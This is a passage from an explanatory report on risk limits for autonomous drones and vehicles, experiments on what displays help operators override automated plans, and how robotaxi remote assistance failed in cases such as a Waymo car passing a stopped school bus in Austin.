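compared with 4.1 per cent from adding the three.

The error is largest when all the failures have the same cause. Suppose a drone has a 1 per cent chance of carrying a faulty altimeter, which would cause a failure on each of the flight's three legs, and that nothing else would cause one. Adding the risks of the three legs gives 3 per cent, but the true risk is 1 per cent. A planner that adds the risks and has a limit of 2 per cent would reject the flight even though it is within the limit.

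Ono, Pavone and colleagues measured the total gap between the limit and the actual failure rate on one simulated map. Plans with limits of 10, 1 and 0.1 per cent failed in 8.05, 0.81 and 0.06 per cent of runs, and the union bound caused only part of the difference. *Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation* suggests using sharper bounds to reduce it further. Raising D by a fifth to make up for this caution would be unwise unless the model were known to be accurate, because an error in the model can easily be larger and in the other direction.

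### Separate limits for separate harms

With a 3 per cent limit, the medicine drone flies over the tents because the planner applies that limit to all failures alike, counting a crash into a lake the same as a crash into a family. The usual solution is to set separate limits for different kinds of failure. In the air taxi simulations, Ono, Williams and Blackmore allowed a 10 per cent chance of failing to use the right airports and runways, a 10 per cent chance of missing the scenic part of the flight, and only a 0.01 per cent chance of entering a no-fly zone.

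The plans met all three limits. The chance of entering a no-fly zone was about 0.003 per cent, compared with 23 to 37 per cent for an older planner that did not account for uncertainty. The safer plans required about 11 to 14 per cent more control effort. Passengers in such a system could accept a higher chance of missing the whales without increasing the danger to anyone else.

A separate limit of 0.5 per cent on the approach would likewise keep the medicine drone away from the tents, no matter how high the operator set D. As with the campers in the river search, somebody other than the operator should probably control that limit.

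Even separate limits don't account for how bad a failure is. Two routes might each have a 1 per cent chance of making a rover late, but one delay could last ten minutes and the other a month. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025) plans rover routes using *conditional value-at-risk*, the average cost in the worst cases, such as the worst 5 per cent. Human planners think somewhat like this. Early in NASA's Mars 2020 mission, operators sent the rover on a long detour around a field of sand ripples because trouble there could have wasted valuable time.

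### Limits that add up

A risk limit that is sensible for one flight can be reckless over many. With a 1 per cent chance of loss per flight, the chance of losing a drone over 20 flights is about 18 per cent. At 5 per cent per flight, it is about 64 per cent. Risk can also accumulate within a mission. If the planner resets the 1 per cent limit before each of ten legs, the total risk can reach nearly 10 per cent, although nobody approved more than 1 per cent.

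*Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) offers a limit that covers a period of time. The chance of a collision in the first T steps has to stay below

a + b × T,

where a is a fixed allowance and b is the rate at which further risk becomes available. Suppose a fire service counts each flight as a step and sets a at 4 per cent and b at 1 per cent. The first flight may then carry a risk of up to 5 per cent, enough to use the gorge. Over 20 flights the limit is 24 per cent. Flying the 0.9 per cent route every time would use 18 per cent, which leaves room to replace one of those flights with a trip through the gorge, but not two. A commander who wants a second trip has to raise the budget for the whole period, and can see how much of it earlier flights have already used.

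## Experiments on what an operator needs to see before rejecting a plan

A commander with a risk budget knows how much risk remains, but someone still has to decide whether to accept the plan the software proposes. For more than a decade, researchers, many working with the US and Australian militaries, have run experiments on what that person should see. In a typical experiment, a volunteer supervises simulated vehicles while software recommends plans that are sometimes wrong, and the researchers compare how well people decide with different displays.

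People usually make better decisions when they can see more of the software's reasoning, but most of the improvement seems to come from accepting good plans more often. There is much less evidence that people get better at rejecting bad plans, which is the skill an override requires.

### Four kinds of information

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed the model behind many of these displays. The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model sorts what an operator might need to know about an agent, meaning software that plans or acts by itself, into three levels. Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 is its reasoning and the constraints it took into account. Level 3 is its predictions, including the likelihood of success or failure, and how uncertain those predictions are. Some later experiments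 add uncertainty as a separate item.

For the search drone that is about to fly home on low battery, the four kinds of information might look like this.

| Information | Example | What it adds for someone deciding whether to override |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The drone will fly to its launch point in ten seconds | What there is to block, and how long is left to block it |
| Reasoning | The battery has only five minutes more than the flight needs | A chance to notice a missing fact, such as a nearer landing place |
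| Predicted outcome | Staying four minutes adds an 8 in 100 chance of losing the drone | A price to weigh against the value of the search |
| Uncertainty | Nobody has measured the wind on the way home | Which part of the estimate to check or distrust |

Chen and colleagues don't think every display needs all of this. They suggest that when time is short, an operator may be able to make a good enough decision from the plan and its predicted outcome alone. That would suit an operator who overrides because of the mission's value. An operator who knows about a nearer landing place would also need to see where the system expects the drone to land, which a bare "8 in 100" doesn't show.

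The model is least useful when the operator suspects a malfunction. A faulty battery sensor would corrupt the system's reasoning, its prediction and probably its stated uncertainty, so a more detailed display could make a wrong plan more convincing. The model also does not separately cover the effects of the override itself, such as whether a cancelled return will start again later.

Chen and colleagues expect an operator to trust an agent less when a transparent display shows that the agent is unreliable, and they would count that as a success.

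### Why a total score can mislead

Chen and colleagues classify an operator's decisions by whether the agent was right and what the operator did.

| Agent's plan | Operator's response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | Hit |
| Right | Overrides it | Miss |
| Wrong | Accepts it | False alarm |
| Wrong | Overrides it with a better action | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Overrides it with another bad action | Error |

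An operator can be right to reject a plan and still choose a bad replacement. For example, a pilot might rightly refuse to let a drone fly home over a campsite, but then land it on a road. Most experiments can't detect this mistake because they offer only two plans, so an operator who rejects the wrong one automatically selects the right one.

False alarms in this sense often result from *automation bias*. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita define it as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which can lead people to favour its output even when other information contradicts it. They look for its causes in the system's design and the organisation around it as well as in the user.

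A high total score can hide automation bias. Suppose an agent is right on five missions out of eight, and operators with a simple display accept 80 per cent of the good plans and reject 60 per cent of the bad ones. They decide correctly on (5 × 0.8) + (3 × 0.6) = 5.8 missions. Now suppose a richer display makes them agree more readily, and they accept 95 per cent of the good plans but reject only half of the bad ones. Their score rises to 6.25, even though more bad plans get through. The problem would be worse in real use, because a system that is wrong once in a hundred times gives operators very few chances to show whether they can reject a bad plan.

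### The IMPACT experiments

IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies) is a US military research project in which one person commands a mixed group of unmanned vehicles with help from a planning agent. "UxV" means an unmanned vehicle of any kind.

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, had each participant complete eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In every mission the agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as its second choice. Plan B was better in three of the eight missions because of information the agent had not taken into account, such as newer intelligence or the commander's intent. Having such information is a common reason for an operator to override an agent. A participant who always accepted plan A would have been right on 62.5 per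 cent of missions.

At higher levels of transparency, people performed better, trusted the system more and found it more usable, with no increase in workload or response time. This was encouraging because earlier research had found that people with more information made better decisions but worked harder and took longer.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, used the same kind of choice with 53 people, each of whom worked with all three displays. The task was to defend a base. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, the journal version, describe the displays as follows:

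- a map of the vehicles and their proposed routes
- the map and an explanation of the agent's reasoning
- the map, the explanation and the uncertainties in the plans.

The number of correct decisions differed significantly between displays (F(2,104) = 10.31, partial eta squared = 0.17). F compares the variation between displays with the leftover variation, and a value this large would occur less than once in 10,000 experiments if the displays made no difference. The partial eta squared means that the display accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation in scores, leaving aside stable differences between participants.

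In the conference paper, the display had a significant effect on how often people rightly accepted the agent's plan, but no significant effect on how often they rightly rejected it. In the journal version, Stowers and colleagues report better performance and better-calibrated trust with the more transparent displays, but overall performance can improve even if people get no better at rejecting bad plans.

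The experiment may have found no effect on rejection partly because it included few bad plans. Each participant saw three per display, so their rejection rate could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent. The 53 participants together saw 159 bad plans per display, compared with 265 good ones, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Still, it can't support a claim that these displays help people override a bad plan.

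Participants did not report a significant increase in workload with the more transparent displays, but they took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read. Stowers and colleagues consider this a minor drawback. It is minor for someone planning the defence of a base, but the delay could matter a good deal to a drone pilot with a ten-second countdown.

Showing uncertainty had mixed effects. The conference paper reports that people seemed to find the system less usable when it displayed uncertainty, yet they performed better and relied more on key parts of the display. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* summarises two studies of interfaces built on the SAT model, in which greater transparency increased operators' trust up to a point, but adding uncertainty did not increase it further. A designer who relied on users' opinions might therefore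 remove information that was helping them.

Questionnaires about explanations are limited because someone can be fully satisfied with an explanation of a bad plan. The one in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which includes a scenario with rescue drones, asks people whether an explanation is satisfying, complete and detailed enough, and whether they trust the system. The answers can still help a designer find confusing wording.

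The IMPACT experiments are all limited in that the participants were students playing the operator, they chose between only two options, and nobody was in danger. The agent was also wrong far more often than any fielded safety function should be. Students who catch an error every few minutes have good reason to keep checking the agent, whereas a drone pilot may have watched a hundred correct returns before a wrong one.

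### Longer experiments in Australia

Researchers at the University of Western Australia and their colleagues have since used a similar task with many more missions per person. The participant sees a map with a search area and two unmanned vehicles, and has to choose the better vehicle. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, and the importance of each score changes between missions. Symbols on the map mark conditions, such as rain, that alter the scores. A program called the Recommender suggests one vehicle.

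With low transparency, participants see how the Recommender weights the three scores. With high transparency, they also see which vehicle it rates better on each score, which conditions it took into account and how much each one changed the result.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested 131 students on 200 missions each, with a Recommender that was right 75 per cent of the time. High transparency made decisions faster and more accurate, lowered perceived workload and increased trust. But Tatasciore and colleagues note that in two of their group's earlier experiments the benefit came more from accepting good advice than from rejecting bad advice, and that another team found more transparency made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

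*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* found the same imbalance. People accepted 94 per cent of correct recommendations with high transparency and 88 per cent with medium transparency, but transparency made no significant difference overall to how often they rejected wrong ones. Among people with the high-transparency display, those whose Recommender was more reliable rejected fewer of its errors. They may have checked it less because it was usually right, which would be a concern for systems such as the F-16's automatic pull-up that are right almost every time.

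In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested whether people would use the extra information better if they asked for it themselves. In the first experiment, 73 students each completed 150 missions, and on 50 they could choose between the low- and high-transparency displays. The Recommender was right 80 per cent of the time. Across both experiments, people chose the high-transparency display on 41 per cent of missions and were more likely to do so when a mission seemed difficult. Their decisions were no more accurate when they could choose than when the display was fixed.

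Participants did not ask for more information when the stakes were higher, either. The stakes were part of a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars, so this finding may not apply to a search for a missing person. Still, it suggests that designers should be wary of putting a vital warning behind a "details" button on the assumption that people will press it when it matters.

In these experiments, people decided faster with the fixed high-transparency display than with the low-transparency one, but no more accurately. When Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues combined all their work with this task, high transparency did improve accuracy. The combined result is probably the better guide because it draws on far more people, but it covers overall accuracy and doesn't show how much better people become at rejecting bad advice.

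The Recommender failed by either missing a relevant condition or miscalculating its effect. With high transparency, a participant could see rain on a vehicle's route and notice that the rain symbol was missing from the Recommender's working. The display was useful because the participant could check it against a separate source, the map. A drone pilot who sees "wind: light" on the screen can check it against the trees, but may have nothing to check "battery: 20 per cent" against unless the display also shows the raw voltage.

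The researchers also included missions on which the Recommender made a mistake in its working but still recommended the right vehicle. A participant who rejected the advice at the first mistake would have chosen wrongly. Similarly, before cancelling the drone's return, a pilot who finds that it has the wind speed slightly wrong should ask whether the correct figure would change the decision.

Extra information also needs time to have an effect. Tatasciore and Loft studied whether more transparency could make up for having less time to decide, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues reviewed such work and conclude that more transparency does not appear to make up for the lost time.

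### What a confidence label does

To save reading time, a label showing the software's confidence could replace the explanation. The 2024 experiment also tested such a label. For 67 of the 131 students, each recommendation came with a note that the Recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The other 64 saw no such note.

The labels made no difference to accuracy overall. When the label showed lower confidence, people rejected more of the wrong recommendations but also more of the right ones, took longer and reported a higher workload. The label changed how willing they were to agree but did not help them tell which recommendations were wrong. It also did not lead them to make better use of the fuller display, although the researchers had thought a low-confidence label might prompt people to study it.

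Tatasciore and colleagues describe a similar problem in an earlier study of airline-style decisions about ice on the wings. Pilots who could see the system's current confidence were less prone to automation bias, but many always disagreed with low-confidence advice, even though some of it was correct.

On a search drone, a pilot who wants to stay may likewise treat a label such as "low confidence in battery estimate" as permission to ignore the warning, although the battery could just as well have *less* charge than the display shows. A message that names the source of the uncertainty is more useful, because the pilot then knows what to check. Tatasciore and colleagues give the example of a message saying that fog's effect on a vehicle's speed is uncertain, and they cite studies in which such messages, together with high transparency, helped people accept good plans.

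### Rescue-drone operators and false detections

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested explanations on DroneResponse, the system in which a responder can forbid a drone's return. Viewers watched recorded missions of about 90 seconds in which four simulated drones searched an area. The researchers paused the video after a drone explained something it was doing, then asked the viewers what was happening. The viewers were 78 online workers, who each watched one video, and seven people with drone experience, who watched all five.

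In one video, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to track it. Of the online workers, 87.5 per cent understood what the drone was doing. But they correctly answered an average of only 23 per cent of questions about the state of the mission, compared with 62.5 per cent for a video in which a drone correctly reported mist. Five of the seven experts also believed that the drone had found a person.

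Most of the workers who saw the false detection checked the drone's video or mentioned wanting to, so a lack of effort does not fully explain their mistake. Many said they found it hard to recognise objects in the video, which may have been too poor to correct the impression the explanation had already given them.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. Their experiment can't quite show this, because every video included some explanation and nobody watched the same false detection without one. The comparison with the mist video is also uneven, since mist may be easier to recognise than a small shape on the ground. The experiment does show that people with relevant experience can accept a false detection while the evidence against it is on the screen.

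The task was harder when two events happened at once. With a short explanation beside each drone on the map, 64 per cent of workers understood both events, compared with 48 per cent with a detailed explanation. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang therefore recommend giving people the minimum they need for an immediate decision. With about 16 workers per video, the difference is only two or three people, so the result is suggestive at best.

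The experts focused on the event that mattered most to them. In one of these videos, a drone correctly reported a person while another falsely reported mist. All seven experts confirmed the person, but only two noticed that the mist report was wrong. An operator looking at a patch of orange under the trees will probably also check it much more carefully than the battery estimate.

The experts were more likely to notice a request for help. When one drone had a mechanical fault, the words "Needs Manual control" and a picture of a hand controller blinked on the screen, and six of the seven experts noticed and said they would take over. This is promising for alerts that call for a single obvious action. Overriding a low-battery return is harder because the operator has to judge whether to act at all.

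Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also advise limiting an explanation to four critical pieces of information, because participants correctly reported about four details on average. Four is a reasonable starting point, but they did not compare four-item displays with displays of three or six items. Participants watched recordings, so none of them had to decide whether to take control or deal with the consequences.

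### Displays that compare routes

A pilot deciding whether to cancel a return needs to compare the outcomes of returning and continuing. An operator who sees only the recommended option has to imagine the other. The US Army has tested a display that scores routes side by side. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2*, Perelman, Wright and colleagues (2020) developed two additions to the control screen for a robotic combat vehicle and tested them with ten civilian employees of the Army's research laboratory.

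The Transparent Route Planner draws the vehicle's whole planned route. The standard screen only draws a line between the start and the destination, so a soldier can't tell whether the vehicle will go through the city or around it. Participants looked at each screen and drew the route they expected. The average area between their route and the real one was about 83 per cent smaller with the new display. A large improvement was to be expected, because the new display showed the real route and participants only had to copy it. Still, the result confirms that showing people the plan is the simplest way to help them predict what a machine will do.

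The Comparator Display scores each route on criteria such as fuel use, radio signal quality and avoidance of possible roadside bombs. Perelman and colleagues tested whether it helped people work out which criteria had shaped a route. Participants could answer mobility, electromagnetic threats such as jammers, physical threats, or all three. Their answers improved by 15.89 per cent on average with the display, and nine of the ten participants did better with it.

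Some of that gain may have come from practice, because every participant answered 44 questions without the display and then the same 44 with it. Participants also found the display's scale hard to understand because it scored each route relative to the shortest one, and the team later changed the scale. The main limitation is that the test measured whether people understood why the vehicle had chosen a route, and nobody had to decide whether the route was good enough to accept. The display also scored only one route at a time during the test.

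The idea still suits overrides. The medicine drone's operator, choosing between a gorge and a detour, would learn more from seeing the time and risk of each route side by side than from a justification of the planner's preferred route. But the results from these ten people don't show that such a display leads to better overrides.

### A gate with simulated approvals

Some newer work on robots treats human control mainly as a matter of permissions. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a software layer between an AI agent and the robot it controls. The layer checks each action against a set of rules and sends some actions to a human for approval, along with the reason and information about the risk.

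Qin and colleagues tested this approval step in a simulated workspace shared with people. With the step in place, the software blocked every medium-risk or high-risk action that lacked approval. Without it, every such action went ahead. But no human took part, and the simulation granted or withheld approval at random. Qin and colleagues say they tested the approval step, not the quality of human judgement.

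A reliable gate is worth having because an override is useless if the system ignores it, but the gate would work equally well for a supervisor who approved everything without reading it. In the same simulation, the monitoring software detected only 24.8 per cent of cases in which a person came too close to the robot, largely because it ignored that signal in settings where the designers did not expect people. A supervisor who waited for an alert would have missed most of these cases.

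### A sample disclosure for the search drone

The drone above the river has nine minutes of battery left and needs four to reach its launch point. The table lists what an alert could show before the pilot cancels the return, and how well the experiments support each item. The numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Wording on the screen | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Flying to the launch point in 10 seconds | **Yes.** People predict a vehicle's movements much better when they can see its plan. |
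| Reasoning | Battery: 5 minutes more than the flight needs | **Partly.** Reasoning helps people accept good plans, but there is little evidence that it helps them reject bad ones. |
| Predicted outcome | Staying 4 minutes adds an 8 in 100 chance of losing the drone | **Partly.** The Australian experiments found benefits when displays showed predictions and reasoning together, so the effect of the prediction alone is unclear. |
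| Uncertainty | Wind on the way home not measured | **Partly.** Performance improved in an IMPACT experiment, although people found the system less usable. |
| Effect of cancelling | If you cancel, the drone will not start for home again by itself | **Untested.** The reason to include it is that drones differ on this point. |

The last item belongs on the list despite the lack of experiments, because the pilot cannot work out by reasoning about the battery what cancelling does to the automatic return.

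Agrawal and colleagues recommend that an explanation include the information the drone had when it decided, the decision, and a rationale a human can understand. The first two rows cover this. The alert leaves out changes in speed and altitude, which seemed to distract people in the DroneResponse experiment, and an overall confidence rating, which did not improve decisions in the Australian experiment. It also avoids yes-or-no questions such as "Continue the search?", which can mislead the person answering, a problem remote robotaxi staff have encountered.

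The five lines contain 49 words and would take about 12 seconds to read at four words a second, which is longer than the whole countdown. It would be better to show all five with the first low-battery warning, while the pilot still has a few minutes, and during the countdown to repeat only the plan, the predicted outcome and the effect of cancelling. The pilot could look at the trees to judge the wind in the meantime.

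A "check" button beside the battery line could show a pilot who suspects a fault the raw voltage and current draw. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang hypothesize that people make better decisions when a display helps them verify a doubtful claim than when it only gives a confidence score.

Testing the whole alert would require trained pilots, many routine flights and a few clearly mistaken returns, such as when the drone has overlooked a landing place or misread its battery. Twenty pilots with five mistaken returns each would provide 100 chances to reject a bad plan. The researchers would need to report those 100 decisions separately from the pilots' total score and record what each pilot did with the drone after cancelling a return.

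## Robotaxis: remote staff who can release a waiting car

The volunteers in these experiments supervised simulated vehicles, but robotaxi companies employ people to assist real ones. A robotaxi is a taxi that drives with nobody at the wheel. When its software can't resolve a situation, such as an unusual road closure, the car can send a question to a worker who may be thousands of miles away. The worker answers or suggests a path, and the software determines whether to act on the reply. The industry calls this *remote assistance*, as distinct from remote driving, in which a distant person steers and brakes.

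A robotaxi that is unsure what to do often stops and waits. If a worker's reply sets it moving again, the worker has overridden that default, perhaps without realising it.

### From question to reply

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that run self-driving vehicles what their remote staff do. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) replied that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion from remote staff only when they can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

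Ryan McNamara, head of operations at Waymo, described his company's process in a separate letter. A Waymo car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. The request goes to an agent with the right certification, who replies within seconds and then returns to a pool to wait for another car. The car stays in control while it waits, and it usually resolves the question before the agent answers. If a reply arrives, the software compares it with what the sensors detect at that moment. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.

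Motional's cars come closer to consent mode. When a car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and sends its plan to an agent, who can approve it or replace it with another path. May Mobility's agents can approve choices that take a car outside its "pre-approved driving behavior", which is close to an explicit request to accept more risk.

Waymo's agents can correct a car that requests help. They do not watch particular cars for mistakes, so they are unlikely to notice when a car does the wrong thing without requesting help.

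### Who has the last word

The office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked the companies for more figures and published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The table combines the letters with the delays listed in that report. Each delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the worker.

| Company | Most that a remote worker can do | Who has the last word | One-way delay |
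|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | The truck | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a driving choice | The car | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest another path | The car | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | The car | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Drive the car at up to 10 mph | The car, except during direct control | Not disclosed |
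| Waymo | Suggest a path, or edge a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph | The car | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Suggest a path | The car | At worst 333 ms |

Tesla gives its staff the most authority. They can change a car's path and, as a last resort, drive it themselves. The car must be stationary or almost stationary when they take over, and its software must grant them access. Waymo's 2 mph tool can only move the car a short distance at fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

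All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. McNamara argues that the number of requests would mean little because the cars resolve most of them on their own. That is a fair point, but the companies could still publish how often cars act on replies and how often those replies are wrong.

Waymo's staffing figures don't show this either, because a small staff could still give frequent help and make regular mistakes. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. If each request took 30 seconds and agents were busy half the time, they could handle about 100,000 requests a day, nearly two for every paid trip. If one reply in 1,000 were wrong, there would be about 100 wrong replies a day, though many would concern trivial matters such as whether the back seat is clean.

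### How much the delay matters

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, while the other six companies keep all their remote staff in the United States. Markey's office argues that distance delays the agents' advice, and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car travelling at 35 mph covers about 13 feet in 250 milliseconds, so a delay of that length could matter a great deal to a remote driver.

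The transmission delay matters much less when an agent is answering a question. Suppose the agent takes five seconds to study the scene and reply. Including transmission both ways, the information is 5.3 seconds old when the car receives a reply from the US and 5.5 seconds old when the reply comes from the Philippines. Moving the agent from the Philippines to Michigan would save only 0.2 seconds. A child could step off the kerb while either agent was still looking, so the car has to check the road again before it moves.

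Fatigue may have a larger effect on the quality of the replies. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, with breaks, while May Mobility's take ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked.

### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms (signs that swing out from the side) extended. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for these signals.

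The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes what happened in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. It sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Three cars passed the bus in the lane next to it, and a fourth passed in the lane beside the Waymo. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind did the same, but nobody was hit.

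The NTSB opened its investigation in January 2026 and released this preliminary account in March. It does not appear to have issued final findings since. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that he expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or early 2028.

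The agent answered a factual question and may not have meant to accept any risk. Most likely, the agent misjudged what was on the screen. But the reply had the same effect as an override, because the car stopped waiting for the bus and drove past it.

Few people who knew the consequences would have chosen to send the car on. It had no passenger, and waiting would have delayed it by perhaps a minute. Suppose passing a bus with active signals is 10,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, because a child might be crossing. The car should then go only if the chance that the signals are active is below about 1 in 10,000, so an agent who is 99 per cent sure that they are off should still keep it waiting.

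### What the agent needed to know

The prompt combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. An agent who was sure of one answer but not the other could not say so in one word.

The question quoted by the NTSB also did not state that the car might drive past the bus after a "No". An experienced agent might already know that, but someone answering many short questions in a shift could easily treat this one as a request to label a picture. The question left out the car's own evidence too, such as whether its sensors had detected a stop arm and how clearly.

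The NTSB has not published what the agent could see. The stop arms were on the driver's side of the bus, facing the Waymo, but cars passing between the two vehicles may have briefly hidden them. If the agent saw a still image, a strobing light could have looked unlit. The agent might also have inferred that the signals were off because other drivers were passing the stopped bus. Carelessness is another possible explanation for the mistake.

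A better prompt might read: "The car has stopped for a possible school bus. Are any red lights flashing or stop arms out? Yes, no or can't tell? If you answer no, the car will pass the bus." That takes about eight seconds to read, which matters little when the car is stationary. Nobody seems to have tested such wording, and the experiments on displays give only limited evidence that more information helps people catch errors. But asking one clear question and stating what the car will do should remove two sources of confusion.

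The agents' incentives may also need attention. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and withdraws their certification immediately after a mistake. The threat of losing certification encourages care, but timing every reply could discourage agents from looking again.

### Why the car did not refuse

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. Markey's office says the Austin case casts doubt on this, and it does, though more for some kinds of advice than for others.

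If an agent suggests a path through a cyclist, the car can detect the cyclist and reject the path. In Austin, the agent supplied a fact that the car could not establish itself. Once the software accepted that the signals were off, driving past the bus would have looked lawful, and the road ahead may well have been clear. The car is therefore least protected against bad advice on the matters where it needs help.

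A stricter design would keep the car waiting until both the agent and the car's sensors indicated that the signals were off. If the sensor readings remained unclear, the car would wait for the bus to leave or pass the question to a senior agent. JPL similarly requires two independent detections before a spacecraft makes a severe response. The two checks in a robotaxi would not be fully independent, because a truck that blocks the camera's view also blocks the agent's. The car would also sometimes wait needlessly, for example behind a bus that had broken down with its lights flashing.

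Markey's office also asks whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Neither explanation seems likely. The agent worked in Michigan, where the median delay is about 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so even up-to-date images should have supported a "Yes".

### Who bore the risk

The children getting on the bus bore almost all the risk, because the agent was in another state and the car was empty. Neither the children nor their parents had agreed to that risk, and the children, like the campers under the search drone, gained nothing from the decision.

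In November 2025 the Austin school district tried to refuse the risk on its students' behalf by asking Waymo to stop operating while school buses were picking them up and dropping them off. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo refused, and that its cars had received at least two dozen violations in the city. A lawyer for the district described one car that passed a bus "while the student was still in the road", according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026).

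Remote agents did not cause all of these violations. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. Its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes cars that stopped for a bus and then drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. Waymo adds that it had designed the software to avoid getting in the way of buses, which may have contributed to the defect.

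Waymo says that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses each week and do better than human drivers, who illegally pass stopped school buses more than 10,000 times a year in Austin. In the January case, human drivers made five of the six illegal passes. But the 10,000 violations come from all of the city's human drivers and the two dozen from one company's fleet, so the totals don't show which is safer. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's rate was perhaps ten times worse than the human rate. A proper comparison would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered.

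The update does not seem to have solved the problem. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB is also investigating an incident on 14 January, on a route for students with special needs, and another on 25 March. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

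### Cars that stay put when others need them to move

Waiting was the right default beside a school bus, but it can be dangerous at a junction that an ambulance needs to cross. When a power cut turned off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and piled up at junctions. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the Department of Emergency Management, told a city hearing that police had to help clear cars from at least four junctions, according to Futurism. Police called Waymo or a tow truck, or moved the cars themselves. One of Carroll's staff spent nearly an hour on hold.

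A power cut is hard for remote assistance because many cars may need help at the same moment. As an illustration, if 700 cars each needed a minute from one of 70 agents, the last would wait ten minutes. Waymo plans its staffing around expected demand by city and time of day, and staffing that suits an ordinary evening could fail in a citywide emergency. An agent in Arizona also can't clear a junction if the car never accepts a path through it.

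In 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin. The car had stopped sideways across the road while trying to make a U-turn. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* explains how a police officer moved it, and the approximate timetable below is based on that account.

| Time in the bystander's video | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car is already blocking the road |
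| 30 seconds | An officer arrives and scans a code on the side of the car with his phone to contact Waymo |
| 60 seconds | He gains access and climbs into the front seat |
| Nearly 2 minutes | With Waymo's help, he has switched off the automated driving and driven the car into a garage |

Waymo says the whole episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and police reported no serious consequences. But the officer needed nearly 90 seconds after arriving, during which he could not help anyone at the scene. If there were no other route, such a delay could leave a person with a severe bleed much worse off.

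After a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building, a deputy constable also had to drive an empty Waymo out of the way of emergency crews (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*).

Remote driving might have cleared the road in Austin sooner. At 2 mph, a car moves 30 feet in about ten seconds, which could be enough to open a lane. But Waymo built its 2 mph tool only to move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road. Moving a car through a panicking crowd could hurt someone the remote agent can't see. An officer standing beside the car can usually judge better whether there is room.

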